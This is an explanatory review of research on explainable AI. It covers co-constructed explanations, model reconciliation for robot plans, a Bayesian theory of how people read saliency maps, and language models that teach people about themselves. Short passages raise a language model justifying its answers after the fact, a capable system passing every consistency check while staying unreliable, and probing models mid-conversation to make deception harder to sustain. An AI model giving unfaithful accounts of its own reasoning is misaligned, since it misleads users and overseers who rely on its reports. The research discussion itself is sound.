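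Explainers spent about a fifth of their turns checking what the other person knew or had understood, which a chart cannot do. Explainees also did a lot of explaining, although some of them were experts. Only 6.2% of the conversations stayed on the main topic throughout.

Explainers asked less knowledgeable people more checking questions, and their conversations with fellow experts moved to related topics more often than those with children (30.9% of turns, compared with 8.4%). But the explainers knew in advance whether they would be talking to a child or a colleague, so they could have made these adjustments without monitoring anyone. The framework's proponents consider this kind of adaptation to a fixed trait inadequate.

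The videos are also an unusual sample, because the participants were performing for a camera and an editor had cut the footage. The annotators agreed only moderately about the labels. The corpus is good evidence that both sides contribute to an explanation, but it can't show which contributions helped, because nobody tested what the explainees had learned.

In *Explainers' Mental Representations of Explainees' Needs in Everyday Explanations*, Schaffer, Terfloth and colleagues (2024) had nine students learn the strategy board game Quarto and explain it to another person, without the game in front of them, so that the person would have a chance of winning. The researchers then replayed scenes from a video of the explanation and asked what the explainer had believed about the other person's knowledge and interests at each point.

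The explainers began with vague assumptions and had formed firm beliefs by the end. Before the meeting, they expected the explainee to care mainly about things like strategy, winning and playing with others, but they started with the pieces and the rules and often failed to anticipate questions about strategy. Several said they had concentrated too hard on explaining to pay attention to what the explainee needed.

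Some explainers stopped although they thought the other person still had gaps in their knowledge. The paper is inconsistent about how common this was. According to the abstract, explainers "often" finished this way, but according to the discussion only "a few" did, and many noticed the gaps only when they watched the video. Stopping despite a known gap can be sensible because, as the explainers pointed out, some details didn't matter and others would make sense only once the person had played the game, but overlooking a gap is a failure of monitoring. The interviews also recorded only what explainers believed about the other person, and the researchers did not check whether those beliefs were right.

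The framework's proponents cite better evidence that monitoring matters from an experiment by Clark and Krych, in which pairs of people worked on a task together. Pairs who couldn't monitor each other made eight times as many errors as those who could. The experiment measured results, although the task was not to explain how something works.

### From people to machines

Miller argues that AI systems should explain themselves in this way because people will expect them to. People readily attribute human traits to machines, so they judge a machine's explanation by the standards they apply to one another.

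This argument is most convincing when it rests on facts about listeners, since the listener is human whether the explainer is a person or a machine. If irrelevant details weaken the effect of relevant ones when a person supplies them, they probably do the same when a bank's chatbot supplies them. Facts about explainers are a weaker guide, because some of their habits come from human limitations. For example, people have to be selective because talking is slow, but a screen can show much more, and more may be better. In a study by Kulesza and colleagues that Miller describes, explanations of song recommendations produced the best mental models when they were both accurate and complete, although such explanations took more effort to use.

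Other human habits are mistakes. In experiments by Lombrozo, which Miller also describes, some people preferred to explain a patient's symptoms with one disease rather than two, even when they had figures showing that the combination was more likely. Miller suggests that a system intended to build trust might give simplicity as much weight as likelihood, or more. But such a system would sometimes offer people the less likely explanation because they preferred it, and Herman's warning about persuasive explanations would fully apply to it.

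Machines could do some of this better than people. Schaffer and colleagues point out that software would not have the mental load that distracted their explainers. People may also be less embarrassed in front of a machine. Howley and colleagues found that students asked more questions when they learned with a robot than with a human teacher.

However, monitoring may be harder for a machine. In the *Wired* conversations, only 16 of the explainees' 760 turns mainly signalled a lack of understanding. A person can notice a frown or a hesitation, but a chatbot that receives only typed text has to wait for the user to admit confusion or ask questions that reveal it. Mathur and Desai (2026), in *Explanations as Dialogues*, imagine a student who gets the same kind of algebra problem wrong three times and receives the same correct explanation each time. The AI tutor detects her errors but not their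 cause, which is that she is misreading which term to isolate. Language models make it much easier to build a tutor that could identify the cause, and researchers have begun to test them as co-constructive explainers.

A further difficulty is that human conversation works partly because people are alike. In an article for Warwick Business School, Nick Chater and Simon Myers observe that nobody can inspect another person's neurons, and that people often invent reasons for their actions without realising it. We cope by questioning each other and noticing inconsistencies, and Chater and Myers propose treating AI systems the same way. But they acknowledge that we can expect other people to have goals and beliefs roughly like our own, and that we can be much less sure of this with a language model.

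Grice's maxim of quality requires speakers to have evidence for what they say. If Sarkar is right, a language model explaining its own answer does not meet that requirement, but people may assume that it does because the explanation takes the form of a conversation. Mathur and Desai describe a traveller who asks an AI assistant why it recommended a destination. It replies that he had mentioned travelling with a child and enjoying the outdoors. He did say both things, and the answer satisfies him, but he can't tell whether they influenced the recommendation or the assistant found them afterwards to justify it. More questions might expose an inconsistency, though Chater and Myers warn that a sufficiently capable system could pass every such check and still be unreliable.

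## The case for computing an explanation from the user's beliefs

The co-construction framework has no method for working out what someone still needs to understand, but researchers who study planning software have one, called model reconciliation. It explains a plan by changing the user's model of the system just enough for the plan to make sense. *Plan Explanations as Model Reconciliation* (Chakraborti, Sreedharan and colleagues, 2017) proposed it as an alternative to a "soliloquy", in which a system justifies its plan using only its own model. A soliloquy may satisfy an engineer who shares that model, but to explain the plan to anyone else, the system needs to find out where their model differs from its own.

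### Why the robot tucks in its arm

A planner is a program that searches for a sequence of actions leading from a starting situation to a goal. It works from a model that lists the available actions and each action's preconditions, effects and cost. The cost of a plan is the total cost of its actions, or infinity if the plan would fail in that model. A plan is optimal if no other plan has a lower cost.

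Model reconciliation uses two such models. The robot plans with its own model, R. The human's model of the robot, H, contains what the person believes about the robot's situation, goal and abilities. A plan that is optimal in R may look wasteful or impossible in H, so the person will want to know why the robot chose it. The software needs its own copy of H, and this copy is a user model.

An explanation is a set of edits, E, to the human's model. Each edit makes H agree with R on one more point, for example by adding a missing precondition. This rule matters, because without it the same search could produce false explanations that people would believe. If π is the robot's optimal plan, an explanation is complete when:

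cost of π in (H + E) = lowest cost of any plan in (H + E)

Someone who accepts the edits can no longer find a better plan than π. The 2017 paper also allows partial explanations, which bring the cost of π closer to the lowest cost without reaching it.

The paper's main example is Fetch, a mobile robot with an arm. Fetch has to tuck in its arm and lower its torso before it moves, or it may topple over. Tucking in the arm lowers the torso automatically. To carry a block somewhere, Fetch picks it up, tucks in its arm, moves and puts the block down. If each action costs 1, the plan costs 4.

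A human operator who knows none of this expects the robot to pick up the block, move and put it down, at a cost of 3. Tucking in the arm looks like a waste of time. The explainer only needs to add to the operator's model that moving requires a tucked arm. The three-action plan then fails in that model and no other plan costs less than 4, so the robot's plan is optimal in both models.

The operator doesn't have to name a foil (the alternative they had in mind), because a complete explanation shows that the plan is at least as good as every alternative in the operator's model. But this can give people more information than they wanted. *Explainable Human-AI Interaction* (Sreedharan, Kulkarni and Kambhampati, 2024) describes a version in which the person names the plans they expected, and the explainer looks for the fewest edits that make π cost no more than those plans.

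### How much to tell

The operator's model differs from the robot's in three ways. The operator doesn't know that moving requires a tucked arm, that moving requires a lowered torso, or that tucking in the arm lowers the torso. The explainer could mention any combination of these facts:

| What the operator learns | Lowest cost in the operator's model | Is the robot's plan optimal there? |
|---|---|---|
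| Nothing | 3 | No, it costs 4 |
| Moving requires a tucked arm | 4 | Yes |
| Moving requires a lowered torso | 4 | No, it seems to fail |
| Tucking lowers the torso | 3 | No, it costs 4 |
| Moving requires a tucked arm and a lowered torso | 5 | No, it seems to fail |
| Moving requires a tucked arm; tucking lowers the torso | 4 | Yes |
| Moving requires a lowered torso; tucking lowers the torso | 4 | Yes, tied with crouching |
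| All three facts | 4 | Yes |

The minimally complete explanation is the shortest one that makes the robot's plan optimal in the operator's model. Here, that means telling the operator that moving requires a tucked arm, since no other single edit would be enough. But this explanation stops working if the operator later finds out that moving also requires a lowered torso. They will then think that the robot has to tuck in its arm and then crouch as a separate action, so its plan will seem to be missing a step.

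A minimally monotonic explanation avoids this problem. It is the shortest explanation after which the plan stays optimal, whatever else the operator learns about the robot's model. For Fetch, it takes two edits. Chakraborti and colleagues choose the two facts about the torso, but the table shows that the fact about the arm and the effect of tucking would also work.

Two other kinds of explanation need no search. A model patch lists every difference between the models. A plan patch lists only the differences that concern actions in the plan, so it can miss the source of the confusion. Suppose the operator also believed that Fetch could push the block to its destination in one action. A plan patch would not mention pushing, since the plan doesn't include it, and the operator would still think there was a better plan.

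| Explanation | Edits for Fetch | Makes the plan optimal for the operator? | Stays optimal if the operator learns more? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plan patch | 3 | Not always | Not always |
| Model patch | 3 | Yes | Yes |
| Minimally complete | 1 | Yes | Not always |
| Minimally monotonic | 2 | Yes | Yes |

A complete explanation can leave people with false beliefs. An operator who hears only the two facts about the torso will think that crouching is enough. They will accept the robot's plan, because tucking has the same cost as crouching. But if they have to drive the robot themselves, they may leave its arm stretched out and tip it over.

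Chakraborti and colleagues regard such omissions as useful. Doctors tell patients less than they tell other doctors, and schools teach Newton's physics before Einstein's. Leaving things out is reasonable if the person only has to accept one plan, but someone who will supervise the robot for years needs a more accurate model.

### Searching for the shortest explanation

The software finds a minimally complete explanation by searching through versions of the human's model. Starting from H, it tries every single edit, then every pair, and so on. For each version, it runs a planner to find the lowest possible cost and checks whether the robot's plan has that cost. The edits that produce the first match are the shortest complete explanation. To save time, the search first tries edits that affect actions in the robot's plan or in the plan the person currently expects.

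The search for a minimally monotonic explanation starts from the robot's model and withholds one fact at a time to find the largest set of facts that the explainer can safely withhold. In the Fetch example, withholding the fact that tucking lowers the torso makes the plan seem to fail, so the software can rule out every larger set that includes this fact without checking those sets.

Chakraborti and colleagues tested the method on standard planning problems. They created the human's model by randomly deleting preconditions and effects. In two of the three problem types, the models differed in ten ways, but the shortest complete explanations needed only one to three edits. In the third, the models differed in five ways and the shortest complete explanations needed four or five edits, so searching for them gained little.

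The search can be very slow because each extra difference doubles the number of possible models. On the slowest problem in one test, it took about 18 seconds with three differences and nearly two hours with ten. A faster version replaces the full check with simpler ones, such as checking whether each action in the plan provides something a later action needs. But on two problems, this version returned three edits when a complete explanation needed five.

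For some systems, the full check may be impossible. *Explainable Planning for Hybrid Systems* (2026) covers systems that combine discrete steps with continuous change, such as a robot whose battery drains as it moves. No algorithm can find an optimal plan for every such problem. The paper questions whether explanations need optimal plans, and people often accept a plan that is good enough.

### Doing what the person expects

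A robot can sometimes avoid having to explain itself by choosing a plan the person already expects. Researchers call this explicable planning. It would not help Fetch, because the plan the operator expects would make the robot fall over. In other cases, the expected plan works but is less efficient.

Chakraborti, Sreedharan and colleagues (2018), in a follow-up study also called *Plan Explanations as Model Reconciliation*, measured this trade-off in a simulated search-and-rescue task. A robot inside a damaged building had an up-to-date map, while its human commander outside had the map from before the disaster. Rubble had blocked some routes and new gaps had opened others. The robot could take the best route and explain it, take the route the commander expected, or compromise:

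| Robot's choice | Average cost of the plan | Average number of edits to explain |
|---|---|---|
| Best plan for the robot | 5.5 | 2.5 |
| Compromise | 8.5 | 1 |
| Plan the person expects | 16 | 0 |

Following the commander's expectations nearly tripled the plan's cost and saved two or three corrections to a map. That is worthwhile only if communication is very difficult. The expected plan also leaves the commander's map out of date, so the same problem will recur on the next task.

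### Testing the method on people

The 2018 paper also reports two experiments with people. In the first, participants played the robot. They saw the correct map, a route and a teammate's outdated map, and marked the changes they thought the teammate needed to see. Each participant explained 12 plans. The researchers told 12 participants to make sure the plan was correct and optimal on the teammate's updated map. They gave another 10 the same instruction but also asked them to use as little information as possible.

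Most people in the first group listed all the differences, while most in the second gave minimally complete explanations. Sreedharan and colleagues take this as a sign that people often naturally work out minimally complete explanations, but the evidence is weaker than that because the second group's instructions amounted to the definition of one. People who weren't asked to be brief preferred to tell their teammate everything, although the maps were small and they had no time limit.

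In the second experiment, 27 participants played the commander. For each of 12 maps, they saw the robot's route and had to judge whether it was optimal or merely workable. They could ask for an explanation, which showed them changes to their map, or skip to the next map. They earned 50 points for a correct answer, lost 20 for a wrong one and lost 5 for an explanation. The researchers also warned them that they would lose 400 points for approving an impossible plan, although no such plan appeared. Participants received $10 and a bonus of up to $10 based on their score.

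Participants who asked for explanations mostly reached the right conclusion, whether they saw a minimally complete explanation, a model patch or a plan patch. On some maps, a plan patch showed only that the route would work, and people mostly didn't mistake this for proof that it was the best route. Most participants found the explanations helpful and easy to understand.

*Explainable Planning for Hybrid Systems* presents this research as evidence that model reconciliation is a natural and effective way to explain plans. The second experiment shows that people can use such explanations. It can't show how much the user model contributed, because no comparison group judged the plans without explanations or with explanations that ignored what participants already knew. It also can't show how well the method would work with an inaccurate user model, because the researchers supplied both maps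 and the software therefore had a perfect copy of each participant's map.

Another result casts doubt on model reconciliation's assumption that people can find the best route on their own map. Participants asked for an explanation about a third of the time even when the robot's route was already optimal on their map. The threat of losing 400 points probably made them cautious, but people also can't reliably find the best route just by looking at a map. *The Emerging Landscape of Explainable AI Planning and Decision Making* (2020), a survey, gives two reasons why people need explanations: their model differs from the system's, and their ability to reason with it is limited. Model reconciliation edits the person's model, so it addresses only the first reason.

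Sreedharan and colleagues suggest several ways to help people with the reasoning, such as breaking the problem into smaller parts or showing them one alternative plan and its cost. The order of the edits can also make an explanation easier to follow. In an example from *Order Matters* (Zakershahrak, Marpally and colleagues, 2020), Amy proposes a trip to some outlet shops. Monica says that her car is ready, then that the rain will soon stop, and finally that the shops are closed for a holiday. Amy has been planning the trip all along and has to start again. If Monica had mentioned the holiday first, Amy could have changed her plan once and used the other facts to plan a visit to the park.

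A minimally complete explanation is a set of edits, and the basic method does not specify the order in which to present them. Zakershahrak and colleagues collected explanations from people and used them to learn which orders people preferred. The preferences depended partly on how much each new fact would change the listener's plan, which suggests that people replan during an explanation rather than after it. In an escape-room task, explanations ordered according to these preferences led to better performance and less mental effort than the alternatives.

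### When the explainer doesn't know what the person believes

The most serious objection is that the software needs access to H. The 2017 paper assumes that the software has a complete copy of H, written in the same formal language as the robot's model. A real operator can't supply one, and may not be aware of holding the beliefs that matter.

If the software is uncertain about only a few of the user's beliefs, it can look for an explanation that works in every case. Sreedharan and colleagues describe a rescue robot that is unsure about four of its commander's beliefs, such as whether a certain path is clear. This leaves 16 possible models of what the commander believes. Checking them all would be slow, but the software needs to check only two. The most permissive model makes every uncertain action as easy as possible, and the most restrictive makes every one as hard as possible. If the robot's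 plan is optimal in the permissive model and would work in the restrictive one, it is optimal in all 16. However, the commander will hear some things they already know.

Asking a question can shorten the explanation. In another example, the robot asks whether the commander knows that a path has collapsed. If the answer is yes, the plan is already optimal in every remaining possible model, so the robot doesn't need to explain anything. Otherwise, it gives the longer explanation. This makes the explanation interactive, and the software can calculate in advance which questions are worth asking.

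In two other proposals, the software learns about the person through dialogue. In *On Model Reconciliation* (2022), the robot proposes an explanation without knowing the human's model, then uses the human's response to work out what that model contains. *Does Your AI Agent Get You?* (2025) assigns a probability to each possible user model. These probabilities start out equal, so each of the eight possible models of Fetch's three facts would begin at 1/8. The software then updates them using the arguments the person makes and how likely the person seems to think each argument is. Both approaches require the person and the software to share a formal vocabulary, which few users of a robot or a bank would have.

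*Model-Free Model Reconciliation* (Sreedharan, Olmo and colleagues, 2019) trains a model on people's reactions instead of representing the user's beliefs. The model predicts whether a user will find each step of a plan understandable after receiving certain facts about the robot, and the software then looks for the smallest set of facts that makes every step understandable. This is much easier to apply, but it predicts whether the person will be satisfied, whereas the original method checks whether the plan is optimal given what the person believes. Herman's warning about explanations that persuade people therefore applies here, although the software can still choose only from facts that are true of the robot's model.

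The software could also assume that the user knows nothing. Sreedharan and colleagues point out that many explanations in machine learning already do this, including those from LIME, a method that explains one prediction by fitting a simple model to the system's behaviour on similar cases. In their terms, LIME gives everyone the same edits to an empty model of the user's knowledge, so it can't correct a particular person's mistake.

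### Working backwards from a question

With a language model, the software may not need a full copy of the person's beliefs, because a question often reveals the relevant one. Besch, Mai and colleagues (2026) tried this in *Model Reconciliation through Explainability and Collaborative Recovery in Assistive Robotics*, using a wheelchair-mounted robot arm that helps people with severe motor impairments do everyday tasks. When a user asks why the robot can't grasp "the greenish cup", the question implies that the user thinks the robot has detected such a cup. The language model matches the phrase to an entry such as "green mug" in the robot's database, then checks whether the robot's current model of the room contains one. If it doesn't, the robot tells the user.

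The software can identify four kinds of difference between the user's beliefs and the robot's model:

- The robot has no information about this kind of object.
- It has information about the object but hasn't detected one in the room.
- It hasn't been trained to perform the action.
- It can perform the action, but a precondition is missing, such as having a bottle in its hand before pouring.

It can also find that there is no difference, because the robot can already do what the user wants.

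Besch and colleagues tested the main parts of the system on 40 situations, running each three times. The software correctly explained missing objects every time and missing preconditions 79% of the time. Some errors came from obscure names in the robot's database. For example, the language model sometimes mistook a cabinet listed under its IKEA product name for an IKEA bag. Adding a short dictionary of such names raised the accuracy to 92%. A similar model that saw only the camera image and a general description of the robot did much worse, so the explanations depended on access to the robot's models.

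These figures measure how often the software gave the correct explanation, as judged by one of the researchers and by the same language model that the system used. There was no user study, so we don't know whether the explanations helped anyone understand the robot better. The approach also depends on people asking questions. An operator who wrongly thinks that Fetch can move safely with its arm stretched out may not ask until the robot has fallen over.

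The wheelchair system does solve another problem with the original method, which is that the robot's own model can be wrong. Model reconciliation requires every edit to be true of the robot's model, so if the robot's sensors have mistaken a closed drawer for an open one, a faithful explanation will be wrong about the drawer. In the wheelchair system, the user can object that the drawer is closed, and the software corrects the robot's model. *Bi-Directional Mental Model Reconciliation for Human-Robot Interaction with Large Language Models* (2025) makes this idea central, assuming that neither side starts with a complete model of the task and using conversation to update both models.

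### Predicting how people will read an explanation

Model reconciliation assumes that people accept each edit and draw only the conclusions that follow from it. The readers of SHAP charts whom Xuan and colleagues studied did not do this. To anticipate people's conclusions, an explainer needs a theory of how they interpret explanations. In *A Psychological Theory of Explainability*, Yang, Folke and Shafto (2022) offer one that makes numerical predictions.

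They propose that people first assume the AI will decide as they would. People then compare the AI's explanation with the one they would have given for each possible decision. The closer the match, the more likely they think that decision is.

Yang and colleagues apply this to saliency maps, which highlight the parts of an image that most influenced a classifier. If x is the image, e the saliency map and c a possible label, a person's belief that the AI chose c follows Bayes' rule:

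P(c | e, x) = p(e | c, x) × P(c | x) ÷ Σ [p(e | c′, x) × P(c′ | x)]

P(c | x) is the prior, which is how likely the person thought the label was before seeing the map. The sum covers all the labels under consideration. The likelihood, p(e | c, x), depends on the similarity between the AI's map and the one the person would have drawn to justify that label:

p(e | c, x) = λ × exp[−λ × (1 − similarity)]

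Similarity runs from 0, when the highlighted areas don't overlap, to 1, when they match perfectly. λ controls how sharply the likelihood falls as the maps become less alike. The exponential curve comes from the psychologist Roger Shepard's research on how people generalise.

Suppose someone has to guess whether the AI labelled a photograph "toaster" or "quill". They would call it a toaster themselves, so they start with an 80% belief in "toaster" and 20% in "quill". The AI's map has a similarity of 0.3 to the one they would have drawn for a toaster and 0.8 to the one they would have drawn for a quill. If λ is 4, the exponential part of the formula is 0.061 for "toaster" and 0.449 for "quill". The λ in front cancels out. Their new belief in "quill" is:

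(0.449 × 0.2) ÷ (0.449 × 0.2 + 0.061 × 0.8) ≈ 0.65

The map has raised it from 20% to 65%. These figures are invented, but participants in one trial of the experiment did switch from expecting "toaster" to correctly concluding that the AI had chosen "quill".

The experiment used 89 images, of which the classifier had labelled 30 correctly and 59 incorrectly. Participants predicted which of two labels the AI had given each image. Forty-one people saw only the images, and their answers supplied the prior. Another 46 also saw the saliency maps. Separate groups of 65 and 72 people marked the areas they thought were important for each label, and the researchers used these markings to calculate the similarities.

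Without explanations, people expected the AI to be correct 73% of the time, although it was correct on only about a third of these images. The saliency maps helped them to recognise its mistakes, but not its correct answers:

| | Predicted the AI's label without a map | Predicted it with a map |
|---|---|---|
| AI was wrong | 33% | 47% |
| AI was right | 86% | 83% |

The theory explains this pattern. When the AI makes a mistake, it has often relied on a part of the image that the person would have ignored, and the map shows this. But the AI can reach the right answer by looking at something odd, and then a faithful map makes people doubt a correct prediction. For 33 of the 89 images, the explanation made people's predictions less accurate.

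The theory's predictions for each image correlated strongly with how often participants predicted the AI's label (0.86, where 1 is perfect agreement). Part of this success must come from the prior, which the researchers had measured on the same images. In a stricter test, the formula predicted people's answers with slightly less error than the prior alone, and the difference was statistically reliable. It also did better than versions that compared the maps pixel by pixel or replaced Shepard's curve with one of a different shape.

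When an explainer has no information about a user, it can reasonably start by guessing that the user expects the AI to think as they do. Sreedharan and colleagues caution against relying on this guess in general, because what people would do themselves can differ from what they expect a robot to do. For example, a person who has never tucked in an arm before walking might still expect a robot to need to. The guess is more likely to hold for image classification, because people find the task easy and have little reason to expect a machine to do it differently.

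Yang and colleagues suggest that developers could use the theory to avoid explanations likely to mislead people. Their experiment did not try this. Its saliency maps showed the areas that helped the classifier reach its answer, regardless of how people would interpret them. The theory is also untested on charts and text, and applying it to new images would require new drawings or software that could imitate them. The formula predicts the average answer of a group, not what one person will conclude. A designer could use it to choose a better saliency map, but everyone would still see the same fixed explanation.

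## The case for having language models teach people about themselves

Model reconciliation needs a formal vocabulary that few users share with a machine. A language model can respond to one person's misunderstanding in ordinary words. In June 2025, Kim and four colleagues at Google DeepMind proposed using this ability to explain language models themselves, an approach they call agentic interpretability. Because the model is explaining itself, the method depends on it being cooperative and reasonably accurate about itself.

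### What the model has to do

Suppose a magazine editor uses a language model to rank short stories and wants to know what it counts as a good story. The definition of agentic interpretability has three parts:

- Proactive assistance: the model takes the initiative. It might mention, without being asked, that it ranks ornate prose highly, or suggest two stories to compare.
- Multi-turn interaction: the editor's understanding builds up over a long exchange, with room for questions and corrections.
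- Mutual mental models: the model represents what the editor knows and misunderstands, and uses this to decide what to say next. Meanwhile, the editor forms a better mental model of the language model.

The user model can be explicit, such as a diagram of what the editor has understood so far, or implicit. If a user says they know nothing about gravitational waves and the language model takes this into account later, Kim and colleagues count that as mental modelling.

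The argument for a user model starts with an explainer that has none. It tries to help, but it doesn't know what the user wants or already knows, so it has to either guess what they need or explain everything. That may be good enough for a simple concept, but it is inefficient for a complex one. Users would also have to keep repeating themselves, for example by reminding the model that they don't know string theory and only want to chat about it.

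The thought experiment shows that an explainer needs information about the user, but that information could be just the transcript. A chatbot that uses the earlier conversation when answering each question already avoids the repetition. If that counts as an implicit user model, almost any modern chatbot has one. A thought experiment can't settle the more interesting claim, that working out what someone has misunderstood helps more than answering their questions well.

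*KnowThyself* (Prasai, Du and colleagues, 2025) describes an assistant that lets people upload a language model and ask questions about it. One language model rewrites the question, a router sends it to a suitable analysis tool, and the system returns interactive charts with an explanation. This makes inspective methods easier to use, but a chat interface alone doesn't meet the definition. The uploaded model doesn't explain itself, and no step tracks what the user has understood.

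### Understanding as a goal in itself

The editor might get better rankings without learning anything. For example, the model could suggest adding sample stories to its instructions, and the editor could follow the advice without knowing why it worked. Kim and colleagues distinguish the goal of making the model do what people want from that of learning something from it. Most interpretability research treats understanding as a means to an end, such as debugging. Kim and colleagues also value understanding for its own sake, because they fear that people will fall further behind the systems they use. They are especially concerned about people without technical training, since opaque technologies have often deepened social divisions.

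One proposed example is a model trained on the whole history of a software project, including its experiments, code changes, failures and discussions. It could point out patterns the developers had overlooked, taking into account what each of them already understood. Over time, this would better prepare them for an unexpected jump in the abilities of the systems they were building.

That benefit is still practical, so "for its own sake" is a slight exaggeration. But it would come much later than a better ranking or a fixed bug, and an evaluation of only the immediate task would miss it.

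### Teaching chess grandmasters

Kim and colleagues want the language model to scaffold the user's learning, and draw on the psychologist Lev Vygotsky's idea that people learn most at the edge of what they can do alone. A good user model would show the language model where that edge is. For a chess player who understands sacrifices but struggles with complex positional play, the language model could design puzzles at the right level and introduce a new idea in small steps.

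The closest real example involves AlphaZero, a program that learned chess by playing against itself and became stronger than any human player. In *Bridging the human–AI knowledge gap through concept discovery and transfer in AlphaZero*, Schut, Tomašev and colleagues (2025) extracted concepts from the program and tried to teach them to four grandmasters, all current or former world champions.

Before it moves, AlphaZero explores many possible continuations. The researchers recorded its internal state, a list of numbers z, at each step of the line it preferred and of worse lines it had considered. They then searched for a list of weights, v, that satisfied:

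v · z (preferred line, step t) ≥ v · z (worse line, step t), for every step t

The dot means multiplying the matching numbers and adding up the results. A v that satisfies the condition represents something AlphaZero's plan has more of than the alternatives. The researchers also reversed the inequality to find things AlphaZero was avoiding. Many lists of weights might satisfy the condition, so they chose the one whose weights had the smallest total size, which sets most of them to zero.

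Next, they looked for concepts that were teachable and new. They took an earlier version of AlphaZero that rarely chose the right move in positions involving a concept, trained it on some of those positions and tested it on others. Requiring an earlier version that rarely chose the right move before training eliminated 97.6% of the candidate concepts. They then discarded 27.1% of the remainder because patterns from AlphaZero's games didn't consistently describe those concepts better than patterns from human games.

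Each grandmaster studied three or four concepts. They first solved four puzzles per concept, then saw the same puzzles with AlphaZero's continuations, and finally tried new puzzles on the same concepts. Nobody named or described the concepts for them. A solution counted as correct if it matched AlphaZero's:

| Grandmaster | Solved before teaching | Solved after teaching | Change in percentage points |
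|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 of 12 | 5 of 12 | +42 |
| 2 | 4 of 12 | 7 of 12 | +25 |
| 3 | 3 of 12 | 5 of 12 | +17 |
| 4 | 6 of 16 | 7 of 15 | +9 |
| All four | 13 of 52 | 24 of 51 | +22 |

In one puzzle, the grandmaster moved a bishop to a natural square. AlphaZero moved the bishop further forward, provoking the opponent to advance a pawn, and then retreated it to the square the grandmaster had chosen. The pawn's advance weakened the opponent's king, which made it worthwhile for AlphaZero to give up its queen a few moves later. The grandmaster who studied this concept solved none of the first four puzzles and two of the next four.

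Performance improved on eight of the 13 concepts, stayed the same on three and fell on two. The average gain was 0.85 puzzles per concept. Schut and colleagues report a standard error (a measure of uncertainty) of 0.12, but with results this mixed, the standard error across concepts must be at least 0.3. They also report the fourth grandmaster's gain as 6 points, but it works out to 9 from the counts.

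The bigger problem is that the study had no control group of people. Schut and colleagues acknowledge that the first round may have primed the grandmasters to look for strange moves in general. The second set of puzzles may also have been easier. The researchers did run a control for the AI student, which learned much less from random positions in AlphaZero's games than from examples of a concept. An equivalent test for people would compare grandmasters who studied the concept with others who studied random AlphaZero moves.

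The study suggests that experts can learn things from a machine that no human has taught them. But AlphaZero can't talk, and the grandmasters learned from fixed examples. Schut and colleagues suggest that a future version could let players try their own moves and see how AlphaZero would respond. Until someone compares the two approaches, the result supports good fixed explanations at least as much as it supports conversation.

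### New words for machine concepts

Examples may be enough for world champions, but most learners will want to talk about a concept, which may not have a name. In *Exploring Human-AI Conceptual Alignment through the Prism of Chess*, Lomasov, Goldfeder and colleagues (2025) studied a neural network that plays at grandmaster level. Its early layers represented human concepts, such as control of the centre, with up to 85% accuracy. In the deeper layers, which drive its stronger play, accuracy fell to 50–65%. Existing chess vocabulary may therefore be a poor guide to what makes the network strong.

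Kim and colleagues suggest inventing words for such concepts, a technique called neologism learning. A word might stand for the model's own idea of a good answer. The editor could then ask for a story that was good in this sense and discuss how it differed from one people would admire.

In *Neologism Learning for Controllability and Self-Verbalization*, Hewitt, Tafjord and colleagues (2025) tested the technique on Gemma 3 4B, a small open model. A language model stores each word as a list of numbers called an embedding. The researchers added a new word, gave it the embedding of an unrelated word as a starting point, and trained the model on questions that ended with "Give me a [new word] answer". They adjusted only the new embedding until the model produced the kind of answer they wanted. They used 2,100 training examples for each word.

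They measured success as the share of a gap that the word closed:

(result with the new word − model's default) ÷ (training examples − model's default)

For example, the model's answers averaged 42.9 sentences by default, while the training examples for single-sentence answers averaged 1.2. The new word closed 98% of this gap, so answers with it averaged about two sentences.

The researchers then asked the model what the new word meant. They put its answers to a dozen such questions through a stronger model, which condensed them into a description, and used the description in place of the word. They also tried single-word synonyms that the model had suggested:

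| Desired answers | Gap closed by the new word | By the description | By the best synonym |
|---|---|---|---|
| Single sentence | 98% | 98% | 86% |
| Flattering | 103% | 100% | 33% |
| Often using the word "like" | 103% | 32% | 5% |
| Wrong | 103% | 127% | 24% |
| Average of all seven concepts tested | 92% | 83% | 39% |

So the model could often describe the effect of a word that it had never seen anyone define. But the test measures how well a description works on a language model. The description for wrong answers included instructions to reply with a random word or string of characters. It made the answers wrong, even more so than the training examples, but a person reading it would expect gibberish.

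Another result shows how far the two kinds of usefulness can diverge. The model offered "lack" as a synonym for the word that produced single-sentence answers. Asking for "a lack answer" cut Gemma's average length from 42.9 sentences to 15.8, and cut the median for a larger model, Gemini 2.5 Flash, from 37 to 4. Hewitt and colleagues call "lack" a machine-only synonym because it reliably makes these models brief, although people wouldn't take it to mean "brief".

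Most of the concepts in the experiment were human ones that the researchers taught to the model, whereas Kim and colleagues want people to learn machine concepts. The closest to a machine concept was the idea of an answer that Gemini would rate as more probable than a reference answer. The model produced such answers 67% of the time when prompted with the new word, compared with 28% when it saw five examples instead. The experiment didn't test whether people could learn to recognise these answers.

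Later researchers have used new words mainly to control models. In *Neologism Learning as a Parameter-Efficient Alternative to Fine-Tuning for Model Steering*, Park, Ramamurthi and Terry (2025) found that, with the same data and settings, a new word steered a model better than LoRA, a common method that trains a small set of extra weights. When they asked the model about a new word, it occasionally made up further words, which wouldn't help a learner much. *Concept Tokens* (2026) trains the new word's embedding on definitions of a concept instead of on answers that display it.

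*Neologism Inoculation Prompting* (2026) gives a new word the meaning of an unwanted trait and includes the word in the model's instructions during further training. The model is meant to associate the trait with the word, which the developers remove from the instructions before release. *Inoculation Midtraining with Learned Neologisms* (2026) applies the idea at an earlier stage of training.

### Changing a model during the conversation

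Surgeons sometimes keep patients awake during brain surgery and talk to them while mapping which areas the patients need. Kim and colleagues propose something similar for language models. A researcher would disable a connection or amplify an activation mid-conversation, then ask the model to explain how its behaviour had changed, and could compare its account with the measured effect. Kim and colleagues also hope this would make deception harder to sustain. They present the idea as a possible research direction and report no experiment.

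An earlier project let ordinary users alter a model's internal state while they chatted with it. Chen, Wu and colleagues (2024), in *Designing a Dashboard for Transparency and Control of Conversational AI*, built a panel beside a chatbot that displays the chatbot's internal model of the user's age, gender, education and socioeconomic status. These traits describe who the user is, and even education is a poor guide to what someone understands or has misunderstood about the chatbot.

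The researchers trained probes on thousands of conversations they had generated, in which a language model played users with known traits. The probes are simple classifiers that turn a weighted sum of the chatbot's internal numbers into a probability, such as the chance that the user is over 64. The dashboard changes how the chatbot represents the user by adding a fixed list of numbers to the chatbot's internal state. In tests with 30 questions per trait, another model used the chatbot's answers to identify which way the researchers had set the trait, and was right at least 93% of the time.

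Nineteen people used the chatbot to choose a party outfit, plan a trip and design an exercise programme. After six turns, the dashboard was right about their age, gender and education 78% of the time on average, compared with at least 94% for the probes on invented conversations. Across all turns, the dashboard was more accurate for men (70.4%) than for women (58.6%).

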